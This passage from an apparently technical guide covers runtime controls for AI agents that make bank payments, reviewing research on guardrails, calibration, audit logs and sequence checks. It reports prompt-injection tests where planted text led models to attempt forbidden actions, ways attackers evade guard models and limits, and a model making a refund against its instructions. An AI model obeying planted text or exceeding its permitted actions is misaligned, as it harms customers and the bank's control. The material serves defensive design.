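A bank should probably also write the same limits into the agent's instructions, since an agent given them makes fewer useless requests. But the model processes those instructions together with text from customers, shops and websites, some of which may come from an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which malicious text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 19% of the time on average, and the 12 cheaper models 60%. GPT-4o-mini always attempted it, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Newer models may well resist such text better, but a bank with 10,000 payments a day has a financial reason to choose a cheaper model.

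With an outside check, malicious text can change the account that the agent requests but not the list of verified accounts, provided the model cannot change that list. If the agent could add a verified account, an attacker would only need to have it add theirs first. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and rules out any policy that comes from model output, even at the drafting stage, and requires the policy to stay fixed during a conversation.

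Some designs give a language model a limited part in the check. In *ActGov* (2026), a separate model labels facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules use those labels to make the decision. A wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision, so for payments the bank should take such facts from its own records wherever it can.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes an outside check that allows, denies or escalates each tool call without using a language model. Its developers put the check in a public hacking contest. A follow-up paper, *APort Vault* (2026), reports 879 attempts at the contest's fifth level, none of which won the $5,000 prize. This is some evidence that the check can withstand real attackers, but a bank's payment system is a much bigger prize and might draw better ones.

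None of this helps if the agent can reach the money another way. The simplest protection is to give only the enforcement point a password or key for the payment system, and to have the payment system accept requests from nowhere else. The same restriction needs to cover the old batch-upload tool and less obvious routes such as goodwill credits and fee waivers. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the check can run inside the agent's application, beside it, or in a central gateway for many agents. A central gateway is probably easier for a bank to audit, but its failure would affect every agent.

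### When the check itself fails

The software at the enforcement point will sometimes crash or lose its connection to the fraud list. The bank has to decide beforehand whether payments then stop ("fail closed") or go through unchecked ("fail open").

The expected loss from failing open depends on whether an attacker can cause the failure. If the failure is accidental and the 10,000 daily payments are spread evenly, an hour's outage affects about 417 of them. At the base rate of 0.1%, fewer than one of those is harmful on average, and the expected loss is at most about £830. Stopping all 417 would annoy many customers and might harm a few. But if a fraudster discovers that a malformed amount crashes the check, they can choose what goes through while it is down, and the base rate no longer applies.

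*Before the Tool Call* therefore requires refusal whenever the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials are invalid, and Tallam's design also fails closed by default. This seems right for payments. The bank can reduce the harm to customers by queuing the stopped requests and rechecking them after the software recovers, so that most customers wait an hour for a refund instead of losing it. Protective actions may need the opposite default. If the agent could freeze a stolen card, a broken check should probably not prevent it.

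Wang and colleagues accept more risk in the part of MI9 that checks sequences of steps. They designed it to avoid halting legitimate work by mistake, which they think is often the worse error, but it may miss a violation if the record of an event arrives too late. Their view may be right for an agent that prepares research, but it is harder to defend for one that sends money.

### What to log

For each request, the bank should record:

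- the request exactly as the agent made it, with the time and the agent version;
- the facts that the enforcement point looked up, as they stood at that moment;
- the version of the rules, the decision, and the rule that produced it;
- the name of anyone who approved or rejected the action;
- what the payment system then did.

It is easy to forget to log the facts behind a decision. If the log contains only "allowed by rule 3", nobody can tell a month later whether the payout details were really unchanged or the lookup returned old data. The log should also include refusals, because a run of them may be the first sign of an attack. Mellafe Zuvic found that when an agent requests a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex returns an error message to the model but raises no security event.

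The log also has to reveal tampering. A common method is to sign each record and include in it a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous record, so that removing a record breaks the chain. Tallam tested this by deleting one record at random from a log, 2,000 times. The chain alone revealed 88% of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, because no later record pointed to the missing one. When the system also kept a signed note of the latest record, it detected every deletion.

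### SAGE-Fin: information is not permission

An agent can have all its facts right and still lack permission to act on them. In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SAGE-Fin around this distinction for agents in financial markets. A rising share price, an analyst's note and a customer's earlier remark are all information, but none of them authorises a purchase.

In SAGE-Fin, ordinary software turns the agent's proposal into a structured request and rejects anything it cannot parse. Each type of request needs certain evidence, which for a live trade includes a fresh price, risk controls, an estimate of trading costs, test results for the strategy and the customer's authorisation. The system keeps a record of missing or outdated evidence, which can reduce what the agent may do or block it altogether. If the evidence is sufficient, the system issues a receipt that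 permits one exact action for one customer, up to a set size and until a set time. The enforcement point checks the receipt against current conditions just before the action runs.

A receipt issued for one purpose cannot be used for another. In the prototype, a proposed purchase of Apple shares had money reserved for it but still failed the final check, because its evidence was out of date, it lacked risk controls and it used language about profit. The payments agent could use a final check in the same way. Suppose a manager approves a held refund at 5:00 and someone changes the payout details at 5:10. A second check at 5:15 would find that the details no longer match the ones the manager approved, and the refund would go back to the manager.

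Tang and colleagues tested SAGE-Fin on 616 cases that they wrote themselves. Under their policy, 587 of the cases should not go through, but a fixed checklist approved 294 of those. A version that checked conditions only when issuing the receipt approved 61, and the full design approved none. The full design's result is not evidence of accuracy, because the same policy defines which cases should not go through. The 61 approvals are more useful because they show what the full design's second check adds when conditions change, although the researchers built many of the cases to test this. Their prototype also made the expected decision in all 616 cases and passed 22 software tests.

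Evidence from live use is more limited. A digital-asset platform used only the part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers. An internal review by a separate team was strongly positive, but the platform did not allow any figures to be published. The parts that control trades and policies have not run live. The prototype also does not stop someone from using the same receipt twice for the same action, so a bank that copied the design for refunds would need to add the limit of one refund per charge.

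### The Five-Plane architecture: approval before an irreversible action

Tallam's architecture puts more weight on whether the bank can undo an action. Before an action runs, the bank classes it as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and irreversible actions need explicit authorisation. One layer of software (a "plane") decides on each action, and four others carry out the decision in the network, the identity system, the computers that run the agent, and the data stores.

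One of Tallam's examples is a bank agent that can read accounts, make transfers and change payee details. The architecture treats an executed payment as irreversible, so a person must approve each transfer before it leaves the bank. Banks already know this arrangement as maker-checker, in which one person prepares a payment and another approves it. The agent can also do only what the customer, the staff member and the task all permit. An agent working for one customer therefore cannot access another customer's account, even if the staff member can.

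Tallam tested the core decision software with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement layers. In 5,000 random chains of delegation, the software always calculated the agent's authority correctly, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the giver had. A decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% took less than 20. At 20 microseconds each, the payments agent's 10,000 daily decisions would take a fifth of a second. The tests did not include looking up accounts and fraud lists, which would take longer. They also did not include a real agent, a payment system or a standard set of attacks, and Tallam describes a full test as work still to do.

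If the bank applied the architecture literally, staff would have to review all 10,000 refunds and transfers, which would take the 333 hours a day that the bank wanted to avoid. The bank can keep the principle but classify payments more finely. It can treat a refund to an account held at the bank as partly reversible, and require a person to review even a small transfer to a new payee at another bank.

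## Set thresholds for checks that return a score

A fixed rule can compare an amount with a limit or an account number with a list, but it cannot recognise a misleading message. The agent might refuse a refund and tell the customer that she has no further options, although she could complain to the ombudsman. A receipt she uploads might contain an instruction for the agent to close her complaint. Or the agent might recommend a fund when she asks what to do with her £2,000, although the bank has no licence to give investment advice. To catch these cases, the bank needs checks that assess meaning. These checks make mistakes, so the bank has to decide how probable a harm must be before it steps in.

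### What the checks receive and return

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. A language-model judge is a general model that receives a written policy and a case and returns a verdict. The two overlap, because most current guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are small language models with extra training on labelled examples.

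The input a check needs depends on the harm it is meant to detect. A check for unlicensed advice needs the customer's question and the agent's draft reply. A check for planted instructions needs the document before the agent processes it. A check on an action needs the customer's request and the tool call, and the difficult choice is what to leave out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The design excludes explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. When the developers included both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

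The drawback is that the classifier cannot distinguish an account number the agent looked up from one it invented. This is easier to fix in a bank than in a coding tool, because the bank's enforcement point already fetches such facts from the bank's records and can pass them to the classifier.

Some checks return only a label. Others also give a probability, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to extract one from a guard model. Before the model prints its verdict, it assigns a number to every possible next word. If u is the number for "unsafe" and s the number for "safe", then:

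probability of harm = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If u is 3 lower than s, for example, the probability is 4.7%.

This works less well for a judge that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually settles the verdict before the model gives it, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes little. Reasoning is also slow. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a reasoning guard with a single-pass classifier. The classifier was about 150 times faster and slightly better at detecting harmful replies, but the reasoning guard was better at detecting harmful requests, mainly those with images. The comparison covered general harms rather than financial ones. Speed matters most for replies, because the customer is waiting, while a payment can usually be delayed by a few seconds.

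### When to allow, escalate or block

Let p be the probability that a payment is harmful. The bank can compare the expected cost of its three options:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | pL |
| Escalate | r + p(1 − c)L |
| Block | (1 − p)B |

L is the loss when a harmful payment goes out. B is the cost of blocking a legitimate one, including the complaint, the phone call and sometimes a lost customer. r is the cost of review, including staff time and the customer's wait, and c is the share of harmful payments that a reviewer catches.

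Escalating is cheaper than allowing when r + p(1 − c)L < pL, which simplifies to:

p > r / (cL)

Escalating is cheaper than blocking when r + p(1 − c)L < (1 − p)B, or:

p < (B − r) / ((1 − c)L + B)

If L = £2,000, B = £40, r = £6 and c = 0.8 for the payments agent, the lower threshold is 6/1,600, or about 0.4%, and the upper one is 34/440, or about 7.7%. The bank allows payments that score below 0.4%, blocks those that score above 7.7% and sends the rest to a person.

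The upper threshold is low enough that the bank blocks a payment with a 10% probability of harm, even though such a payment is nine times as likely to be legitimate as harmful. Blocking is cheaper than escalating because reviewers miss one harmful payment in five. Escalating the payment costs £6 plus 10% × 20% × £2,000, or £46, while blocking it costs 90% of £40, or £36.

The thresholds also depend on the amount. If the other costs stay the same:

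| Possible loss | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 3.8% | 42.5% |
| £2,000 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| £20,000 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

A single pair of thresholds for all payments would therefore send too many small refunds to staff and let too many large transfers through. (B probably rises with the amount too, since blocking someone's house deposit costs more than £40. That would raise the blocking threshold in the last row.)

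The formulas assume that reviewers never reject a legitimate payment, always have time for another case, and catch enough harm to justify their cost, which here means at least 15% of harmful payments. Reviewers may catch less. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If the bank's reviewers caught harmful payments at that rate, the bank would do better to drop review and block everything above 2%.

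Another assumption is that every harm has a price. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) uses similar accounting for language-model systems, adding up the costs of computing, retries, review and expected failures. But it leaves out harms that nobody can sensibly price and caps their probability instead. A payment to someone on a sanctions list is one of those harms, so the bank should not weigh it against £40 of inconvenience.

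The most important assumption is that p is a real probability, but many checks return a number between 0 and 1 that isn't one.

### Most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose a check returns only yes or no, catches 95% of harmful payments and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On an ordinary day, with 10 harmful payments and 9,990 harmless ones, it flags 9 or 10 of the harmful payments and about 200 of the harmless ones. Only 4.5% of these roughly 209 flags are right.

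Since 4.5% lies between the two thresholds, the bank should escalate the flagged payments. Reviewing them costs about £1,260 a day, harmful payments that reviewers miss cost £3,800, and those the check misses cost £1,000. The total is about £6,100, compared with £20,000 without a check and £9,000 if the bank blocked every flagged payment.

If a better check cut the false positive rate to 1%, 8.7% of flagged payments would be harmful. That is just above the upper threshold, so blocking all flagged payments would cost slightly less than reviewing them.

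### How to check that scores are calibrated

Scores are calibrated if about 5% of the payments with a score of 5% turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other score.

A test set with too many harmful cases can make scores greatly overstate the probability of harm in live traffic. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a set in which half the payments are harmful, and it gives a live payment a score of 90%. In the test set, that score raised the odds of harm from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the evidence multiplies the odds by nine. In live traffic, where 10 in 10,000 payments are harmful, the odds start at 10 to 9,990. Multiplying by nine gives 90 to 9,990, a probability of only 0.9%. The bank should escalate this payment, but it would block it if it treated 90% as the true probability.

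To check calibration, the bank can score a month of past payments whose outcomes it now knows, group them by score and compare each group's average score with the share that was harmful. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Payments | Average score | Harmful payments | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | 291,000 | 0.02% | 60 | 0.02% |
| 0.4% to 7.7% | 8,000 | 2% | 80 | 1% |
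| Above 7.7% | 1,000 | 30% | 160 | 16% |

The scores in the upper two groups are about twice as high as they should be. A payment with a score of 10% probably has about a 5% chance of being harmful, so the bank should send it to a reviewer instead of blocking it.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, would hide this. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighting each group by its number of cases. Here it is less than 0.1 percentage points, because 97% of payments are in the bottom group. The bank should therefore look separately at the scores near its thresholds, which takes a lot of data. If 10,000 payments each have a 0.4% chance of being harmful, about 40 would be harmful on average, but the count could easily be 28 or 52 by chance.

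Once the check is live, the bank also stops learning what would have happened to the payments it blocks. It can recover some of this information by having staff investigate a random sample of the blocked payments.

Published guard models are poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for replies, and several models were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that every public guardrail they tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points on at least one kind of input it was not trained on. These inputs included logs of agents' actions, which a payments check would receive. Overconfident mistakes let harm through without review, while correct verdicts with too little confidence fill the review queue. Pham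 and colleagues reduced the average error by 35 points by training a small guard model on the same 1,000 cases rewritten in several formats, including conversations and agent logs.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds a measure that suits this decision well, the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Reviewers are least likely to see these errors. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the paper's tests, had a high rate of them.

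A bank can often correct the scores without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides u and s by a constant, which developers choose so that scores match outcomes on labelled cases. Dividing by 2 turns the earlier 4.7% into 18%. This corrects overconfidence and keeps the cases in the same order, but it cannot correct for a wrong base rate because it only moves scores towards or away from 50%. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down, so it can correct both problems.

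*NEXUS* (2026) used Platt scaling to calibrate a risk score for agents that use tools, and reduced the calibration error to 1.3%. That is a good result, but 1.3 percentage points is more than three times the payments agent's lower threshold. The developers chose their thresholds, 0.70 and 0.75, using 63 cases. A sample of 63 real payments would probably contain no harmful ones, so a bank should not copy the thresholds or the sample size.

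### How guardrails perform on financial cases

General-purpose guardrails miss most finance-specific risks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) tested four of them on 10,400 messages to financial question-answering systems and 7,340 replies, collected while people tried to make the systems misbehave. With their standard instructions, the guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe messages and at most 12% of the unsafe replies. Almost none flagged a question about whether to buy a particular fund today. They also rarely flagged ordinary business questions, but mostly because they flagged so little overall.

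Adding the financial categories to the instructions helped one model, Google's ShieldGemma, which then caught 73% of the questions seeking financial advice or recommendations. But it also flagged 33% of ordinary business questions. The researchers suspect training had tied the models to their original categories, and that new instructions could not undo this.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, tested newer guard models on simulated financial agents that could change records, using 856 attacks and 107 harmless tasks:

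| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% | 718 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% | 877 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% | 1,496 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless tasks more often than attacks, so it did worse than chance on this test. Llama Guard 4, which Yang and colleagues call the most practical choice, would flag about 3,000 payments a day at the payments agent's base rate, and about 6 of those would be harmful. A flag would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, still below the 0.4% at which a review pays for itself, so the bank would be right to ignore it. The attacks in the test differ from the bank's ten bad payments, and 107 harmless tasks is a small sample, but the flag rates would have to be very different to change this conclusion.

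Running these models costs far less than dealing with false alarms. At an assumed £1 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), checking all 10,000 payments would cost between £7 and £15 a day, about the same as reviewing two payments.

Training on financial rules seems to help a lot. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on cases built from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, then tested it on 1,020 questions and replies that financial experts had labelled. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. On replies, their model scored 85, against 73 for the best general guard model and 64 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1.

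The model scored 90 on questions and GPT-5.1 scored 74, but a check that flagged every question would score 84, because 73% of the questions broke a rule. A further test used 100 questions based on policies from new sources. The model caught 52 of them, which gave it a score of 68, and it caught 88 after training on those policies. All 100 questions were violations, so the test could not measure false alarms. The model covers only Chinese rules, so a British bank would have to build its own version.

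These tests all predate the newest general models, which would probably do better as judges. Anthropic's coding classifier, which runs on a model from early 2026, suggests how much better. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real actions by employees' coding agents, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

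If those rates held for payments, the full system would flag about 48 payments a day, 8 of them harmful. That is about one correct flag in six, which is enough to justify blocking. But the 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. Nobody has shown that the rates apply to payments as well as code.

### Ryt Bank's guardrail, and the limits behind it

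Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments by chatting with an AI system. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. The guardrail, a version of the bank's own language model trained on labelled examples, checks each customer message before the rest of the system acts on it and can take earlier messages into account. Its categories include fraud, money laundering, requests for private data and attempts to manipulate the system. A separate component screens images. When someone reports a new kind of attack, the bank can update the guardrail's instructions within hours and retrain it later.

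The guardrail returns a safe or unsafe label, the category of any violation and a message for the customer. It does not return a score, so the bank cannot adjust a threshold or send only the uncertain cases to staff.

The paper does not report what share of harmful messages the guardrail catches or what share of harmless ones it blocks. It reports that fewer than 1.5% of cases in production contained hallucinations (false statements by the model), mostly in answers to general questions. The bank tolerates hallucination rates of up to 0.5% in payments and 2% in general answers. These figures are useful for judging the whole service, but they do not measure the guardrail's error rates.

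In addition to the guardrail, Ryt Bank uses ordinary software to check the payment details, balance and transaction limits, and to screen for money laundering. The customer must then approve every transfer, and give a second proof of identity for larger amounts. Customer approval works well when the model has misunderstood an amount, but it would do little to stop fraudulent refunds at the invented bank, because a fraudster who asks for a refund will also confirm it.

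Gehrmann and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker with enough time and attempts will eventually get past the safeguards of a generative AI system. Even a well-calibrated score offers limited protection, because it reflects past payments, and an attacker who learns which requests get low scores will send more of them. The bank should therefore use the score to hold or block payments that pass the fixed rules, but never to approve payments that the rules refuse. The fixed rules then limit the loss when the classifier fails. If refunds above £2,500 need approval, an attacker who gets 20 refunds past the classifier can take at most £50,000, and a daily limit per customer would reduce that further.

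## Check the whole sequence, not only each step

Unlike with the earlier rules, the bank cannot check a daily limit per customer by looking at one refund. It also has to know what the agent paid that customer earlier in the day. Many policies in finance likewise apply to a whole case or day, while most guardrails test one step.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) names the failure in which every step passes its own check but the complete sequence breaks the firm's policy. Better checks on single steps cannot fix this, because no single step contains the evidence. Three of the four authors are affiliated with RunCtrl, a company in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. The paper reports no experiment, its examples are invented, and its detector exists only as a design. It therefore shows that such violations are possible, but not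 how common they are or how many the detector would catch.

### Four ways that correct steps add up to a violation

An insurer's policy requires escalation of any application with three or more material exceptions. The agent's first component finds four: an expired certificate, two locations under one address, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in the floor area. A second component treats the two locations as one property, leaving three exceptions. A third removes the past loss as a duplicate of a known claim, and a fourth classes the floor-area discrepancy as immaterial. Only one exception remains, so the router does not escalate the application. Kurady and colleagues call this authority creep, because the components that tidied the file have in effect determined who reviews it. No single component is at fault, since any one removal would still have left three exceptions and triggered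 escalation.

The router can fix this by recounting from the original evidence, but only if components mark exceptions as resolved instead of deleting them. The recount also has to separate genuine corrections from judgement calls. The paper does not count genuine corrections as authority creep, and two of the three removals could be genuine. If the locations are one property and the loss is a duplicate, the right count is two and the insurer never had to escalate. A language model asked to make this distinction may simply agree with the model that removed the exceptions. A cautious insurer would let a component lower the count only when software with fixed rules can confirm the correction, for example because two records share a claim number.

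In threshold laundering, the check runs too early. An insurer refers accounts with more than $250,000 of losses in five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes and goes to an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but no check runs on the new total of $285,000. Repeating the check on the final figure just before the insurer commits fixes this. The payments agent's final check for changed payout details works the same way.

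The third type is a cumulative sum violation. For example, a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The firm has to add a check that keeps a running total, because it has no existing check to move or repeat.

Context collapse can hide facts from a human reviewer. An insurance application contains five facts that together call for a referral, including a large past loss marked "under investigation" and a note about pending litigation. Each component summarises the file for the next one. The early summaries give the amount of the loss but drop "under investigation", and later ones omit the loss entirely. The underwriter receives only one of the five facts and approves the application. Each summary was faithful to the one before it, so comparing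 adjacent summaries reveals no error. The insurer can address this by keeping the original file and making the decision again from it before committing. This can cost nearly as much as handling the case without automation, so it best suits large or doubtful cases.

There is some measured evidence for this last type. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models shorten sections of 300 quarterly company filings to about 4% of their length. Other models then judged whether each text was good or bad news for the share price. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings after summarising, compared with 7.0% when the same model read the original again. Caveats, comparisons and similar context fell from 25% of the facts to 9%. Longer summaries did not remove the problem. Telling the summariser to keep the qualifiers is an easy improvement and cut the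 changes to 21.2%, but that is still about three times the rereading rate.

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested hand-offs between agents on bank identity and money-laundering cases. When one agent handled the whole case, it lost none of the relevant facts it had found. When a coordinating agent relied on written reports from others, a 32-billion-parameter open model lost the relevant fact in 22 of 26 cases, and GPT-4.1 mini lost it in 1 of 18. Losing a sign of risk led to missed escalations, and losing an innocent explanation led to needless ones. The two models got 8 of 596 cases fully right and are far behind current models, so the effect is probably much smaller in a new system. Using one agent for the whole case avoids it.

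### Keep running totals

A fraudster could get around the invented bank's £2,500 limit by asking for four refunds of £2,400 instead of one of £9,600. Suppose the bank also requires a person to approve any refund that takes a customer's total for the day above £4,000. The first refund goes through, but the second would bring the total to £4,800, so it waits for approval.

A daily limit should count payments over the previous 24 hours. If the total resets at midnight, a fraudster can take £4,000 at 23:55 and another £4,000 at 00:05. The software also has to check the total and add the new amount in one operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it may compare both with the same old total and allow both. It should also include payments awaiting approval in the total, and subtract them if the reviewer refuses.

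The bank also has to choose whose total to keep. A fraudster who takes over 20 customers' accounts and sends every refund to one receiving account can stay below each customer's limit. A second total for each receiving account would catch this. Kurady and colleagues warn that totals fail when one person appears under several identities, and a more complete record of the agent's actions does not help with that.

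### Build the check as a finite-state machine

The usual tool for checking the order of events, which totals do not capture, is a finite-state machine. This software is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state when particular events arrive. It is fast because it needs only the current state and the next event, and an auditor can read the whole rule on one page.

Suppose the bank requires two different people to approve any transfer above £10,000 within an hour. The agent requests a transfer of £18,000 at 14:00:

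| Time | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14:00 | None | Idle |
| 14:00 | The agent requests the transfer | Awaiting approval, none of two |
| 14:06 | Priya approves | Awaiting approval, one of two |
| 14:09 | Priya approves again | Awaiting approval, one of two |
| 14:21 | Tom approves | Approved |
| 14:21 | The enforcement point sends the payment | Complete |

If Tom has not approved by 15:00, the machine moves to "expired" and the payment never runs. A rejection from either person also ends the request. If the amount or payee changes, the approval count resets to zero.

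Each payment needs its own state machine, and an approval must count only for the payment that the person reviewed. If the bank holds 200 payments a day for half an hour each, about four are waiting at any moment. MI9, the Barclays researchers' framework, identifies its machines by agent rather than by payment, so an approval for one transfer could clear another unless the bank adds the payment's identifier. In the dual-control example by Wang and colleagues, the machine leaves its idle state when an agent requests a bank transfer and accepts the transfer if a manager approves within 60 seconds. That limit is too short if the manager needs two minutes to review a payment.

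Some policies cover more than one agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper, describes a firm that must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds together with the restricted data. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, so a check can detect the problem only if it receives both agents' records.

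The same method handles the skipped search in the sofa case. The machine starts in the state "not searched" and moves to "no shop refund found" only when the bank's ledger returns that result for this charge. A refund request can run only in the second state. If the agent starts skipping the search more often, the bank sees more blocked requests instead of paying customers twice.

Running totals fit poorly into such a machine because every possible total would need its own state. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks sequences of tool calls and keeps totals in separate counters. The machine receives only whether a condition holds, such as the total still being within the limit.

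### Hold the payment or detect the missing approval later

The £18,000 transfer is safe because it waits at the enforcement point. Suppose the bank sends it at 14:00 and uses the same machine only to watch for approvals. At 15:00 the machine correctly reports that the second approval is missing, but the money left an hour earlier. Detecting a missing approval afterwards is therefore enough only for payments the bank can reverse.

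*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) reviews theoretical work on which rules software can enforce by watching another program. If the software can only allow an action or stop the program, it can enforce rules that forbid something, such as a payment leaving before two approvals. A rule that something must eventually happen is harder to enforce. If every refund must lead to a message to the customer, the software can never prove that the agent has broken the rule, because the message may still come. A deadline solves this. If the message is due within an hour, the violation is certain once the hour has passed without one. ContrAgent also treats the end of the session as a deadline and prompts the agent to finish the task before then.

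Khoury and Hallé also separate actions that the software can prevent from those it can only observe. The bank can hold its own refund, but it cannot stop the furniture shop from returning the £2,000 the next day. The customer would then have the money twice, and the bank could only notice the double refund and recover the money.

Tests with working models suggest that holding actions is effective when the firm can write the rule exactly. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, which checks each tool call against ordering rules and records such as the original order. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund against its instructions, and Agent-C blocked the call. On retail and airline tasks, compliance with policy rose from 77.4% to 100%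 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows largely from the design, since Agent-C rejects any call that breaks the rules. The share of tasks completed within policy is more informative. It also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, as a model can often make a valid request once it is told why the first one failed.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with softer controls on 40 simulated bank tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

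| Control | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 65% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 58% | 100% |
| A second language model judges each call | 42% | 100% |
| ContrAgent | 70% | 100% |

The two softer controls were just as safe but stopped much more legitimate work. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work, and they wrote its rules from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring. The results therefore show how well ContrAgent enforces correct rules. It does not enforce a rule that a bank leaves out of its own procedures.

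### Examine the MI9 evaluation

The MI9 test also covered the framework's sequence checks. Of its 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 contained no attack. Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two set-ups, each pairing a tool that records what software does (OpenTelemetry or LangSmith) with Open Policy Agent, a general rule checker.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry set-up | LangSmith set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
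| Share of violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Share of violation types detected | 94.41% | 84.44% | 60.46% |
| Share of detections with a full causal record | 0.822 | 0.448 | 0.348 |
| Share of violations with an early warning | 0.672 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Share of attempts blocked at runtime | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

The last row matters most for payments. If MI9 blocked 57.8% of the invented bank's 10 harmful payments a day, about four would still go out, costing roughly £8,400.

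The detection rates are weaker evidence than they look because the test relied almost entirely on language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and scored the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs. MI9's rules are ordinary software, but the paper does not describe running them on a working agent. The researchers hid the correct answers from the judge and used separate prompts for writing and judging, but models from the same family may well still agree on what a violation looks like and how a good monitor would respond.

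The comparison also favours MI9. It received records of an agent's plans, changes of goal and use of memory, but the two other set-ups did not, which partly explains the gap of 31 percentage points between MI9 and LangSmith. Real agents may not report changes of goal as clearly as they appear in synthetic logs. The test also provides little evidence about skipped approvals or split payments, because most of the scenarios involve other problems, most commonly prompt injection, attempts to extract a model's training data, and data poisoning.

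The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of detections that were false alarms, whereas the usual rate is the share of harmless cases that were flagged. The paper's measure looks good when violations are common, and about two thirds of these scenarios contained an attack.

The reported value of 0.0121% is hard to interpret and too uncertain to use for planning how many reviewers to hire. With about one detection per attack, it would mean less than a tenth of one false alarm in the whole test. It may be an average over scenarios with many detections each, or the researchers may have meant the fraction 0.0121, which is 1.21% and would mean about 8 false alarms. If all 8 came from the 362 harmless scenarios, the usual false positive rate would be 2.3%, and the payments agent would have about 226 false alarms a day.

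Late records may cause false alarms as well as missed violations. MI9 waits a short time for records that arrive out of order and then processes whatever it has. Wang and colleagues say this never produces a false alarm, but their transfer example seems to contradict them. Suppose a manager approves the transfer after 50 seconds but the record arrives after 75. If MI9 has stopped waiting by then, it has already reported a missing approval.

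*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) describes a better approach, in which the checker can return "unknown" as well as "satisfied" or "violated". A late record can settle an unknown verdict but never reverse a definite one. A payment at the enforcement point should keep waiting while its verdict is "unknown".

### Record enough to run the checks

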